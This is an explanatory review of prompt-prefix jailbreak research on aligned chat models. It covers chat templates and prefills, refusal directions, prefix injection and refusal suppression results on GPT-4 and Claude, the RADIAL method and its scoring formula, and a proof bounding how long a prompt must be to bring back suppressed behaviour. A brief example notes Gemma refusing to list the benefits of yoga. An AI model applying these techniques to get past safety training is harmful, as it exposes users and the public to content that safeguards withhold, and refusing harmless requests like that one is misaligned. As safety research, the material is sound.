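# Prompt-prefix and repetition attacks on aligned language models

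## How a chat model's answer begins and who controls the text before it

Prompt-prefix and repetition attacks are ways of getting an aligned language model, one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker leaves the request mostly unchanged and adds text around it, such as a phrase that invites agreement, an opening that the model has to continue, a long run of examples, or a single word or symbol repeated many times. These methods all rely on the fact that a language model produces its answer one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it.

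### Tokens and the probability of an answer

Those pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The answer ends when the software picks a token that means "stop".

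The chain rule of probability gives the chance of a whole answer. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T for the tokens of the answer. Then

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked for the capital of France gives "The" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "capital" a probability of 0.9 after "The", and that the remaining words are nearly certain. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" then has a probability of about 0.63, with nearly all the uncertainty in the first two words. Once the text contains "The capital of France is", "Paris" follows almost regardless of how likely that opening was.

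The same calculation applies to refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, computes this product for each reply on a list of typical refusals and adds the results to estimate the probability of refusing. The sum leaves out any refusal that isn't on the list, so its accuracy depends on how complete the list is.

### The chat template

A chat model receives the turns of a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, stresses that chat models continue this sequence just as other such language models do. The chat template converts a list of messages into the sequence. It inserts control tokens, which have no ordinary meaning and mark structure, such as the start of a message or a change of speaker.

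OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the guide to its gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them. The user asks, "What is 2 + 2?" The model receives a control token that starts the message, the word "user", a control token that separates this label from the content, the question, and a control token that ends the message. The input then ends with the starting token again and the word "assistant". Together, these two form the response marker, the text after which the model's own answer begins. The model then writes a short note of reasoning, followed by "2 + 2 = 4" and a token at which the software stops.

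Hugging Face warns that a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it if the programmer leaves out the response marker. Models don't share a common format, even when they are trained from the same base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of tags around each user message, and the closing tag serves as the response marker, while Zephyr-7B labels every speaker. The format also affects safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models before and after training on another model's outputs, while removing the template piece by piece. The retrained models were less safe than the originals under several of the reduced formats, especially those without the tokens that mark the beginning of the text and the end of a turn. The size of the gap varied considerably with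 the format, but no single piece of the template explained it.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, which makes it harder to say where the answer starts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers split the reasoning into sentences, kept progressively longer portions of it, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. They chose requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on the reasoning that came first. For such requests, the opening that matters may be the start of the reasoning, well before any word that the user reads.

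### From the prompt to the first word

A base model, trained only to predict web text, does not consistently refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in a second stage, usually with some mix of example replies and human preferences between replies, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes. The resulting model still predicts the next token, but some of the probabilities have changed. The change is easy to find at the start of the answer. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) measured first-token probabilities in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. After harmful requests, the word "I", as in "I cannot", had an average probability of 0.95. No word dominated after harmless requests, where the most likely, "Here", averaged 0.26. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for the same change by comparing an aligned model with its base version token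 by token, and builds on earlier findings that alignment acts mainly on a small set of tokens. Researchers call the concentration of this change in the first few tokens of the answer shallow alignment.

Attention carries information from one token to another. At each position in the sequence, the model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it layer by layer. In every layer, attention assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Later text cannot change what the model has computed for an earlier position, but everything before the answer can influence the answer, whoever wrote it. Because the weights always add up to one, text that receives more weight leaves less for the request. Some tokens, usually the first in the sequence, receive far more weight than their meaning warrants.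 These are called attention sinks.

A refusal direction is a pattern in the activations whose strength tracks whether the model will refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Burdisso and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct. By their count, erasing the direction bypassed refusal on 99% of harmful requests,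 and adding it produced refusals on every harmless one.

Arditi and colleagues took their readings at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. The model's state at the response marker already contains a good deal of information about the first word of the answer. That state depends on the form of the request as well as its topic. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how closely activations in Llama-3.1-8B align with the refusal direction, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. Questions on hazardous subjects that the model mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored under 0.04, and the model answered them. The pattern was much weaker in a second model, Qwen3-8B.

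A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Work that *Minionese* (2026) reviews separates recognizing harm from refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while an attack suppresses the refusal. The single direction is still useful, though, for tracking how inserted text affects a model.

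### Three places to insert text

An attacker can add text in the user's message, among the control tokens around the response marker, or at the start of the answer. Which of these places the attacker can reach depends on whether they type into a chat service, send requests to a provider's server through an API (a programming interface), or run an open-weight model on their own machine.

| Place | User of a chat service | Programmer using an API | Person running an open-weight model |
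|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control tokens around the response marker | Only if the service turns typed markers into real ones | Only if the provider's server does so | Yes |
| Start of the answer | No | Depends on the provider and the model | Yes |

Text in the user's message can influence how the model begins its answer but cannot determine it. One common form is prefix injection, an instruction to begin the answer with given words. The instruction comes before the response marker, and the model may or may not follow it.

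Whether outsiders can write control tokens depends on how the server's software tokenizes their text. Anyone can type the characters of a marker into a text box. The tokenizer may encode them as the single reserved token used throughout the model's chat training, or as several ordinary word fragments that spell the same thing. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the effect of this difference by planting a fake turn in the output of a tool that a model was using. Encoding the forged markers as ordinary fragments reduced the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the fake turn from its wording. They also found that chat training strengthens a model's preference for the reserved tokens.

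The usual protection is a tokenizer setting that encodes typed markers as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Zhan and colleagues checked the configurations of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that for 255 of them the setting does not cover tokens that frame tool output.

A prefill is text that someone else places after the response marker, and the model continues it as if it were its own. Programmers have long used prefills legitimately, for example to control the format of a reply. Hugging Face shows a reply that starts with the first characters of a data record, so that the model fills in the rest in the right format. Providers now differ on whether to allow prefills. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that the API rejects them from the Claude 4.6 models onward, though earlier models still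 accept them. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* still offers them as a beta option, and also lets the programmer supply the model's reasoning.

People who run a model themselves control the whole sequence, including the first words of the answer, and no provider can take that control away. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) add in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these users can also switch off any outside filter on inputs and outputs, which leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard.

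### Shifting the odds and writing the opening

The chance of a harmful answer splits into two parts if every possible opening counts as either refusing or complying:

P(harmful) = P(refusing start) × P(harmful given that start) + P(complying start) × P(harmful given that start)

In another example, also with invented numbers, a model begins with a refusal 98% of the time and by complying the other 2%. It goes on to give harmful content in 0.1% of the answers that begin with a refusal and 90% of those that begin by complying. The total chance of a harmful answer is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 1.9%, and complying starts account for about 95% of that risk. The model looks safe almost entirely because it rarely starts by complying. If it is forced to start that way, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90%, even though its parameters haven't changed.

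Some attacks, such as adding text to the user's message or extra control tokens before the response marker, change the probabilities from which the model samples its first word. If such an attack raised the probability of a complying start from 2% to 50% and changed nothing else, the total probability of compliance would be about 45%. A prefill instead writes the opening directly. Struppek and colleagues formalize the difference: in ordinary use the model samples every token of the answer, while under a prefill of k tokens it samples only from token k + 1 onward. The probabilities from there on depend on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

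The split is exact for a single request, but the step from 1.9% to 90% assumes that an attacker's opening works as well as the average complying opening the model would choose by itself. The 0.9 is that average, and a particular opening may do better or worse. An attack through the user's message changes the prompt that all the terms depend on, so it can also raise the chance of harm after a given start, and the overall chance of harm is not limited to 90%.

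Sorting openings into refusing and complying groups also takes some judgement. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses two lists of eight tokens, one for refusing, which includes "Sorry" and "unable", and one for complying, which includes "Sure" and "Here". It counts "I" as refusing, though many helpful answers begin with it, and the same doubt applies to the 0.95 that Burdisso and colleagues measured. Longer openings are less ambiguous. *Prefix Probing* (2025) scores whole refusing and agreeing phrases by their average log-probability and uses the difference to detect harmful prompts without generating an answer.

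Most experiments instead report the end result as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge (a rule, a model or a person) counts as harmful. From a rise in this rate alone, we can't tell whether the attack made the model more likely to start by complying or more likely to produce harm once the answer had begun.

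## Text in the user's message that induces agreement: two experiments from 2023

A chat service user can't write the model's answer, but they can add inducing text, which is text in the prompt that makes the model more likely to comply. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested two kinds on the leading closed models of the time, instructions to start the answer with certain words and instructions to avoid certain words. In *Analyzing the Inherent Response Tendency of LLMs* (2023), Du, Zhao and colleagues used a less direct method, surrounding the harmful request with ordinary tasks that the model was inclined to accept.

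### Prefix injection and refusal suppression

In prefix injection, Wei and colleagues instruct the model to begin its reply with words that look innocuous but commit it to complying. Suppose a developer has told a cooking assistant not to discuss desserts. A user asks for a cake recipe and adds that the reply must open with a cheerful promise to share it. If the assistant writes that promise, a refusal in the next sentence would read oddly, and the model's training text contains few such reversals.

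Wei and colleagues call the underlying problem competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. On this account, prefix injection exploits the conflict twice. The model follows the instruction about the opening because its training penalized refusing harmless instructions. It then carries on with the answer because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, made a refusal very unlikely after an opening of that kind. For a prompt x that includes the instruction, and an opening o, the chain rule gives

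P(o, then a harmful answer | x) = P(o | x) × P(harmful answer | x, o)

The attack needs the model to be likely both to write the opening and to comply after writing it. The model will readily write a bland opening but can still refuse afterwards, and it may never write an opening that sounds harmful in itself.

Refusal suppression gives the model a list of rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and several words common in refusals. None of the rules requires anything harmful. According to Wei and colleagues, a model that follows them assigns less probability to the tokens that start a typical refusal, which leaves more for the tokens that start an answer. Once the answer has begun, pretraining again makes the model more likely to continue it than to reverse abruptly. Refusal suppression depends more on instruction following than prefix injection does, since the attacker never specifies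 an opening.

The probability freed by forbidding certain words may not go to compliance, because a model can also refuse in unusual words. Wei and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 politely declined a request without using any of the forbidden words.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" contrasts competing objectives with a second weakness, mismatched generalization, in which a request arrives in a form that safety training did not cover. Its main example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn to read Base64 during pretraining without learning to refuse requests written in it.

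### Results on GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They could only send messages and read replies. The main test set had 32 harmful requests, half from examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 and half from transcripts of Anthropic's testers trying to draw out harmful behaviour. Developers had used such examples to inform safety training, so the models should have been hard to attack with these requests. Each model generated one answer per request, always using the most probable next token.

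The researchers read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, harmful answers on the topic of the request, and unclear cases. They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy or usefulness. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Text added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
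| The same instruction, with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A list of rules about style only | 22% | 25% | 69% |

The control keeps the instruction to start with fixed words but changes those words to a neutral "Hello!" Success fell from seven requests to two on GPT-4 and from nine to one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so asking for a fixed opening is not enough by itself. The GPT-4 gap is small, and a different set of 32 requests might have narrowed it considerably. The opening that Wei and colleagues tested was a long, gleeful sentence in which the speaker throws off all restraint, whereas "Hello!" is short and polite and agrees to nothing. The drop could therefore come from the missing agreement, the missing persona or both.

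Prefix injection failed on every request to Claude. In the example that Wei and colleagues print, Claude began with an apology instead of the words it was told to use, so the attack failed at the first factor. Claude correctly answered a harmless question under the same instruction, so the format wasn't the obstacle. The published rates for the GPT models combine the two factors, so they don't show how often the model ignored the instruction and how often it wrote the opening and then refused.

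The control for refusal suppression is less neutral. Its inverted rules tell the model to consider apologizing and adding a disclaimer, which pushes it towards refusal, and no request succeeded under them. A better comparison is another attack from the same experiment, which uses a list in the same format but with rules only about style, such as a limit on word length. It did about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4, somewhat better on Claude and far better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues also attribute this to competing objectives, because the models' stock refusals are written in a professional style that the rules make unlikely. But the result fits just as well with the idea that any demanding set of rules makes a model less likely to refuse.

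Prefix injection and refusal suppression were more effective in combination. Together with Base64 encoding, they succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% to Claude, compared with 34% and 38% for Base64 alone. So at least one of the two helps on Claude, where prefix injection alone had never succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoding, and all its answers to the combined attack were unclear. A stronger combination, which also restricted style and format, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% to Claude.

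To check that these rates held beyond the 32 requests, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write a larger set and removed every request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without an attack. The strongest combination of attacks succeeded on 93% of the remaining 317 requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. They ran only their three best attacks on this set, so the evidence for prefix injection and refusal suppression on their own comes only from the original 32 requests.

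### Scoring ordinary instructions

Du and colleagues observed that a successful attack gets the model to agree. They suspected that models agree to some everyday instructions more readily than others, and that combining these instructions with a harmful request might lead the model to agree to that request too. Their method, RADIAL, ranks ordinary instructions by how readily they induce agreement, then places a few of the highest-ranked around the harmful request in one message.

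To build the ranking, they wrote 20 general replies that agree to a request, like "Sure, here's the information", and 20 that refuse. They then took 30,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks for training models to follow instructions. For each instruction, they computed how likely a model was to produce each of the 40 replies.

Let X be an instruction and y₁ to y_n the tokens of one stock reply. Du and colleagues add up the probability of each token, given the instruction and the earlier tokens of the reply. They divide this by the same sum for whichever token the model finds most likely at each position:

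R = Σ P(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / Σ max_y P(y | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

R equals 1 if every token of the stock reply is the model's own first choice, and is lower otherwise. Averaging R over the 20 agreements gives T_a, and averaging it over the 20 refusals gives T_r. The score of the instruction is then

Score = T_a / T_r

A higher score means the instruction shifts the model further towards agreeing. Each model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, with a good number of instructions far from the center on both sides.

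R can be high even when the model is unlikely to write the reply, because R uses the sum of the token probabilities, while the probability of a sequence is their product. In an invented example, an agreement has five tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and gives a different token 0.9. Once the first token is there, each of the other four is the most probable token, with a probability of 0.95. The agreement's token probabilities sum to 3.81 and the highest probabilities at each position sum to 4.7, so R is about 0.81, which looks like a strong tendency to agree. The product of the agreement's token probabilities is about 0.008, so the model would write this agreement less than once in a hundred tries.

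If the probability of the first token rose from 0.01 to 0.9, the agreement would become 90 times as likely, but R would only rise from 0.81 to 1. The sum gives every token equal weight, although agreements and refusals mostly differ at the first token and the later words of a stock phrase follow almost automatically from the earlier ones. The paper's formulas also label the first token 0 but start the sum at 1, which is probably a numbering mistake. Read literally, they leave out the first token, so R would not change in this example.

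A measure based on the product, or on the average log-probability that *Prefix Probing* uses, would avoid the problem. Still, the score only has to rank instructions usefully, and Du and colleagues could test the ranking by using the instructions in attacks.

### RADIAL against randomly chosen instructions

The attacks used 100 harmful requests in English. Three of the target models had been trained on human preferences, the stage that Du and colleagues associate with safety. These were the Chinese open-weight models Baichuan2-7B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM2-6B. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. Its judgments matched those of human readers about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a method that searched for typical refusal words.

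| Attack | Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan2-13B | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| Prefix injection, one attempt | 71% | 40% | 37% |
| Random instructions, one attempt | 32% | 20% | 46% |
| Random instructions, two attempts | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| RADIAL, one attempt | 73% | 63% | 58% |
| RADIAL, two attempts | 93% | 75% | 76% |

The two-attempt rows count a request as answered if either attempt worked. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can try again, but it favours RADIAL over prefix injection, which had only one attempt. With one attempt each, RADIAL was barely ahead on Baichuan2-7B and more than 20 points ahead on the other two models. The prefix injection here asked for a short, sober agreement with no persona. Its success on these small models suggests that an opening can work without the theatrical tone of the one Wei and colleagues had tested,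 although GPT-4 and Claude might have responded differently.

A role-play prompt from a public website outperformed RADIAL on some models. It reached 90% on Baichuan2-13B but only 10% on ChatGLM2-6B. Du and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on human preferences. With two attempts, RADIAL reached 41% on one and 57% on the other, while the role-play prompt reached 99% and 88%. When Du and colleagues translated the harmful requests into Chinese but kept the surrounding instructions in English, RADIAL still succeeded on 59% to 83% of requests to the first three models.

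Many of the successful attacks produced only brief harmful answers. In one setting, Baichuan2-7B gave such answers to 46 of the 100 requests, perhaps because the surrounding tasks each called for a single sentence. When asked to elaborate, the model gave more detail in 38 of those cases.

As the rows for random instructions show, these worked less well than high-scoring instructions on all three models, but much better than the request alone. This suggests that the effect isn't only a matter of extra tasks distracting the model from the harm in the request. By this comparison, random instructions account for about a third of RADIAL's two-attempt gain on Baichuan2-7B and three quarters of it on ChatGLM2-6B.

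Those shares are rough, because the two attacks differ in more than the choice of instructions. The random version put the harmful request between the other tasks and told the model to ignore them, and RADIAL's prompts did not. Du and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only the instructions' scores while keeping the number of instructions and the position of the request fixed. On average, the highest-ranked instructions worked best, followed by others with high scores, then random ones, and finally those with low scores. Distraction alone can't easily explain this order, since low-scoring tasks should be as distracting as high-scoring ones. The score therefore helps identify effective instructions, even though the arithmetic behind it is odd.

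Wei and colleagues had already found that adding extra tasks makes attacks more effective on larger models. When they hid the harmful request among random writing tasks, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude, well above prefix injection alone. They classified this as mismatched generalization, reasoning that safety training rarely includes such mixtures.

Another test by Du and colleagues complicates the idea of induced agreement. They gave the model the same instructions in separate turns, with the harmful request usually in the last one, and the attack's success rate dropped substantially. If the earlier tasks had simply made the model agreeable, one might expect the effect to last into the next turn. One possible explanation is that when a single message lists the harmless tasks first, the model starts its answer with those and reaches the harmful request in the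 middle of a reply that is already complying. In separate turns, the harmful request gets its own answer, which the model can begin with a refusal. That would also explain why random instructions help. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation, and read the drop as support for their own.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Both wordings from 2023 are still used as standard tests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, attacks its models with adapted versions of each.

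Prefix injection can still work very well on a model with no extra protection. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it succeeded on 98.2% of harmful prompts, but on only 3.3% after the researchers added a defence that uses the refusal direction. Human attackers had much less success in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), in which Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked 48 students to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, over several turns of conversation. Dialogues that combined prefix injection with other techniques succeeded 31.1% of the time (19 successes). The wider family of attacks that give the model conflicting goals, including refusal suppression, succeeded in 11.9% of dialogues, and plain requests in 6.4%.

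These rates don't form a trend. Some of the students' tasks had nothing to do with harm, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The term "prefix injection" also covers somewhat different attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues use it both for instructions about how the reply should begin and for text that poses as an earlier part of the conversation.

Evidence on commercial models comes mainly from related attacks. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) restricts the model to a multiple-choice format, which, like refusal suppression, leaves little room to decline. On one set of requests in Chinese, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a recent flagship model, gave harmful answers 33.3% of the time in one condition and 92.0% in another, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so 2.3% and 28.7% of the time in the same conditions. Models of about the same age can therefore differ widely in how they respond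 to a restricted answer format.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated 11 published attacks of several kinds on eight of OpenAI's GPT models and four of Meta's Llama models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the original request. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. Larger models were not always more resistant, since small models sometimes resisted an attack only because they couldn't follow its instructions. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly resisted Base64 attacks because it couldn't read the encoding.

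A success rate measured on one model may also depend on chance details of its training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models of a billion parameters, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and compared 91 attack templates on the resulting 150 models. Models pretrained on the same data with different seeds had the same best template in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety examples differed.

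Strong attacks did carry over to some extent. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke another model, trained on the same data in a separate run, about 93% as often. The ranking of attacks with similar success rates does not carry over, so it is hard to conclude much from the gap between 22% for prefix injection and 25% for refusal suppression on GPT-4, or from RADIAL's narrow lead over prefix injection on Baichuan2-7B. Chang and colleagues used very small models, and the same instability may not occur at the scale of GPT-4, but nobody has retrained a commercial model several times to check.

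### Competing objectives and other explanations

Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence for competing objectives as indirect. Their theory led them to attacks that worked, which counts in its favour. But the success of the style rules shows that the theory constrains the results only loosely, because almost any instruction that makes a standard refusal awkward counts as a competing objective, even if it has nothing to do with refusing.

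They also argue that larger models won't remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objective. The method behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore always trades off against these two penalties. The falling success rates that Huang and colleagues measured suggest that developers can shift the balance a long way without abandoning the general approach. They don't refute the argument about size, since developers also changed the safety training of newer models.

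Du and colleagues computed the probabilities of agreement and refusal for each ordinary instruction by itself, and then counted how many attacks succeeded. They did not measure how much those probabilities changed for the harmful request when the instructions surrounded it. That would have measured the mechanism more directly, and it was possible because the models were open-weight. High-scoring instructions may also share other features, such as a topic or a short expected answer, that help the attack for reasons unrelated to agreement.

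*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews evidence that recognition of harm appears at the tokens of the request and refusal just after them, and that some attacks weaken the refusal without reversing the judgement of harm. This gives some support to the competing objectives explanation, in which the model registers the harm but another goal outweighs it. The evidence is also consistent with the added text simply disrupting the link between recognizing harm and refusing, with no rival goal involved.

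*Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of open-weight models, offers five hypotheses for why models comply with some harmful requests and refuse others. One is that presenting a request as an engineering problem activates a circuit for following instructions, which outweighs the circuit for refusing. Another is that refusal depends more on particular trigger words than on the user's intent. The paper proposes a test for each hypothesis but does not establish a mechanism.

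A direct test of Wei and colleagues' account would separately measure how often the instruction produces the opening and how often harmful content follows that opening. A prefill, which writes the opening into the answer, isolates the second factor.

Even then, the opening of an answer doesn't always determine the rest. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding small internal changes that would make a model refuse again. Refusal is judged by the first token of the answer, so the method fails when an attacked model's answer begins with the same token as a refusal. In one case the token was "I", used as the Roman numeral at the start of a list of writing tasks. In another, the model wrote a complete sentence of refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. If pretraining always favoured continuing over an abrupt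 reversal, as in the competing-objectives account, the second answer should have stayed a refusal.

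## A proof about how long a prompt must be to bring back a suppressed behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses assumptions about the model's probabilities to predict how much text an attacker needs to override safety training. Competing objectives may explain why added text can do this, but they don't predict the amount. The paper's framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved part and a rare ill-behaved part. If the assumptions hold, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it always leaves some prompt that brings the behaviour back, and that prompt can be quite short.

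### The mixture and its assumptions

The framework gives each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The score can measure politeness, honesty or any other trait. B(s) is the average score of the next sentence the model would write after a prompt s.

Wolf and colleagues write the model's probability for a whole text, prompt included, as a weighted sum:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

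P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has seen any prompt. One can picture P₋ as what the model learned from hostile web pages and P₊ as what it learned from everything else. The theorem needs three conditions:

- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays bad. After every possible prompt, its average score is at most γ, a fixed negative number.
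- The two parts stay distinguishable. If P₋ writes a text, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, given the sentences before it. The average of ln(P₋/P₊) for the new sentence must exceed a fixed number β, however long the text already is.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its unit here is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

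Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the ill-behaved part becomes rarer. Making that part a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to the prompt, whether α starts at one in a hundred or one in a billion.

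### The proof as an update of odds

After a prompt s, the model is still a mixture of the same two parts, but their weights have changed. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of the ill-behaved part against the well-behaved part are

odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is far more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore shifts the weight towards P₋. The proof finds one by sampling sentences from P₋. Each sentence adds more than β nats on average to the log-likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊, so k sentences add more than βk on average. At least one k-sentence text must reach this average, and the proof uses it as the prompt.

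In the last step, Wolf and colleagues use these odds to show that the model's average score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). A long enough prompt makes this difference smaller than ε, and since P₋ never scores above γ, the model then scores below γ + ε. A further theorem, which also assumes a limit on how much the evidence varies from text to text, shows that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ would work as prompts.

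Suppose α is 0.0001 and each sentence carries 0.5 nats. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. To reach 9 to 1, the prompt has to supply ln 9,999 + ln 9, or about 11.4 nats, which takes 11.4/0.5 ≈ 23 sentences.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 1 to 5.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
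| 23 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |

The first ten sentences seem to have almost no effect, although each one multiplies the odds by 1.65, just as the later ones do. A tester who stopped after ten might conclude that the model was safe. If P₋ always scores −1 and P₊ always scores +1, the theorem's formula gives a slightly longer prompt of 25 sentences, because the proof rounds up in a few places.

### Protective prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

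Developers often put a protective system prompt before the user's text. In the mixture, this is evidence for the well-behaved part, and the attacker has to outweigh it. For a protective prompt of m sentences, Wolf and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most this many extra sentences:

(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is the most evidence that a protective sentence supplies on average, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ratios estimated on a real model (1.5 for β′/β and 0.35 for σ/β) and δ at 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the prompt needed to bring back the behaviour. Protection grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length and is always finite. The proof assumes that the protective text is a typical sample from P₊, which a developer's list of instructions may not be.

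In a conversation, the model's own replies play the same role. An early refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for P₊, so an attacker who starts with a weak request has to make up for the refusal later.

A developer can also sample several replies and show the user only the best-behaved one. The attack then succeeds only if every reply is bad. Sampling n replies adds (ln n)/β sentences to the theorem's bound. In the example above, choosing from 100 replies would raise the requirement only from 23 sentences to 33, while taking a hundred times the computation.

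### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built stand-ins from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023. They used the unmodified chat model as P₊ and, as P₋, a copy trained on statements that express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. The two differed by about 20 nats per sentence for disagreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration. At 20 nats, one sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. If real attacks supply anything like that much evidence, a single opening sentence could plausibly matter. But a copy trained repeatedly on a few hundred statements probably differs from the original more than any natural part of the model would, so the estimate may be far too high.

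In a second experiment, they gave the chat model longer and longer samples of text from an ill-behaved copy. After each sentence, they drew 32 replies and labelled each by hand from its first sentence alone. All the replies were still good after one sentence. The model lost its alignment at around three sentences, close to the value of ln(1/α)/β that they had estimated from how quickly the chat model's probabilities approached those of the copy. A default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

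They repeated this on the base model and estimated a β of 1 to 2 nats, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. From this they conjectured that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has a larger effect.

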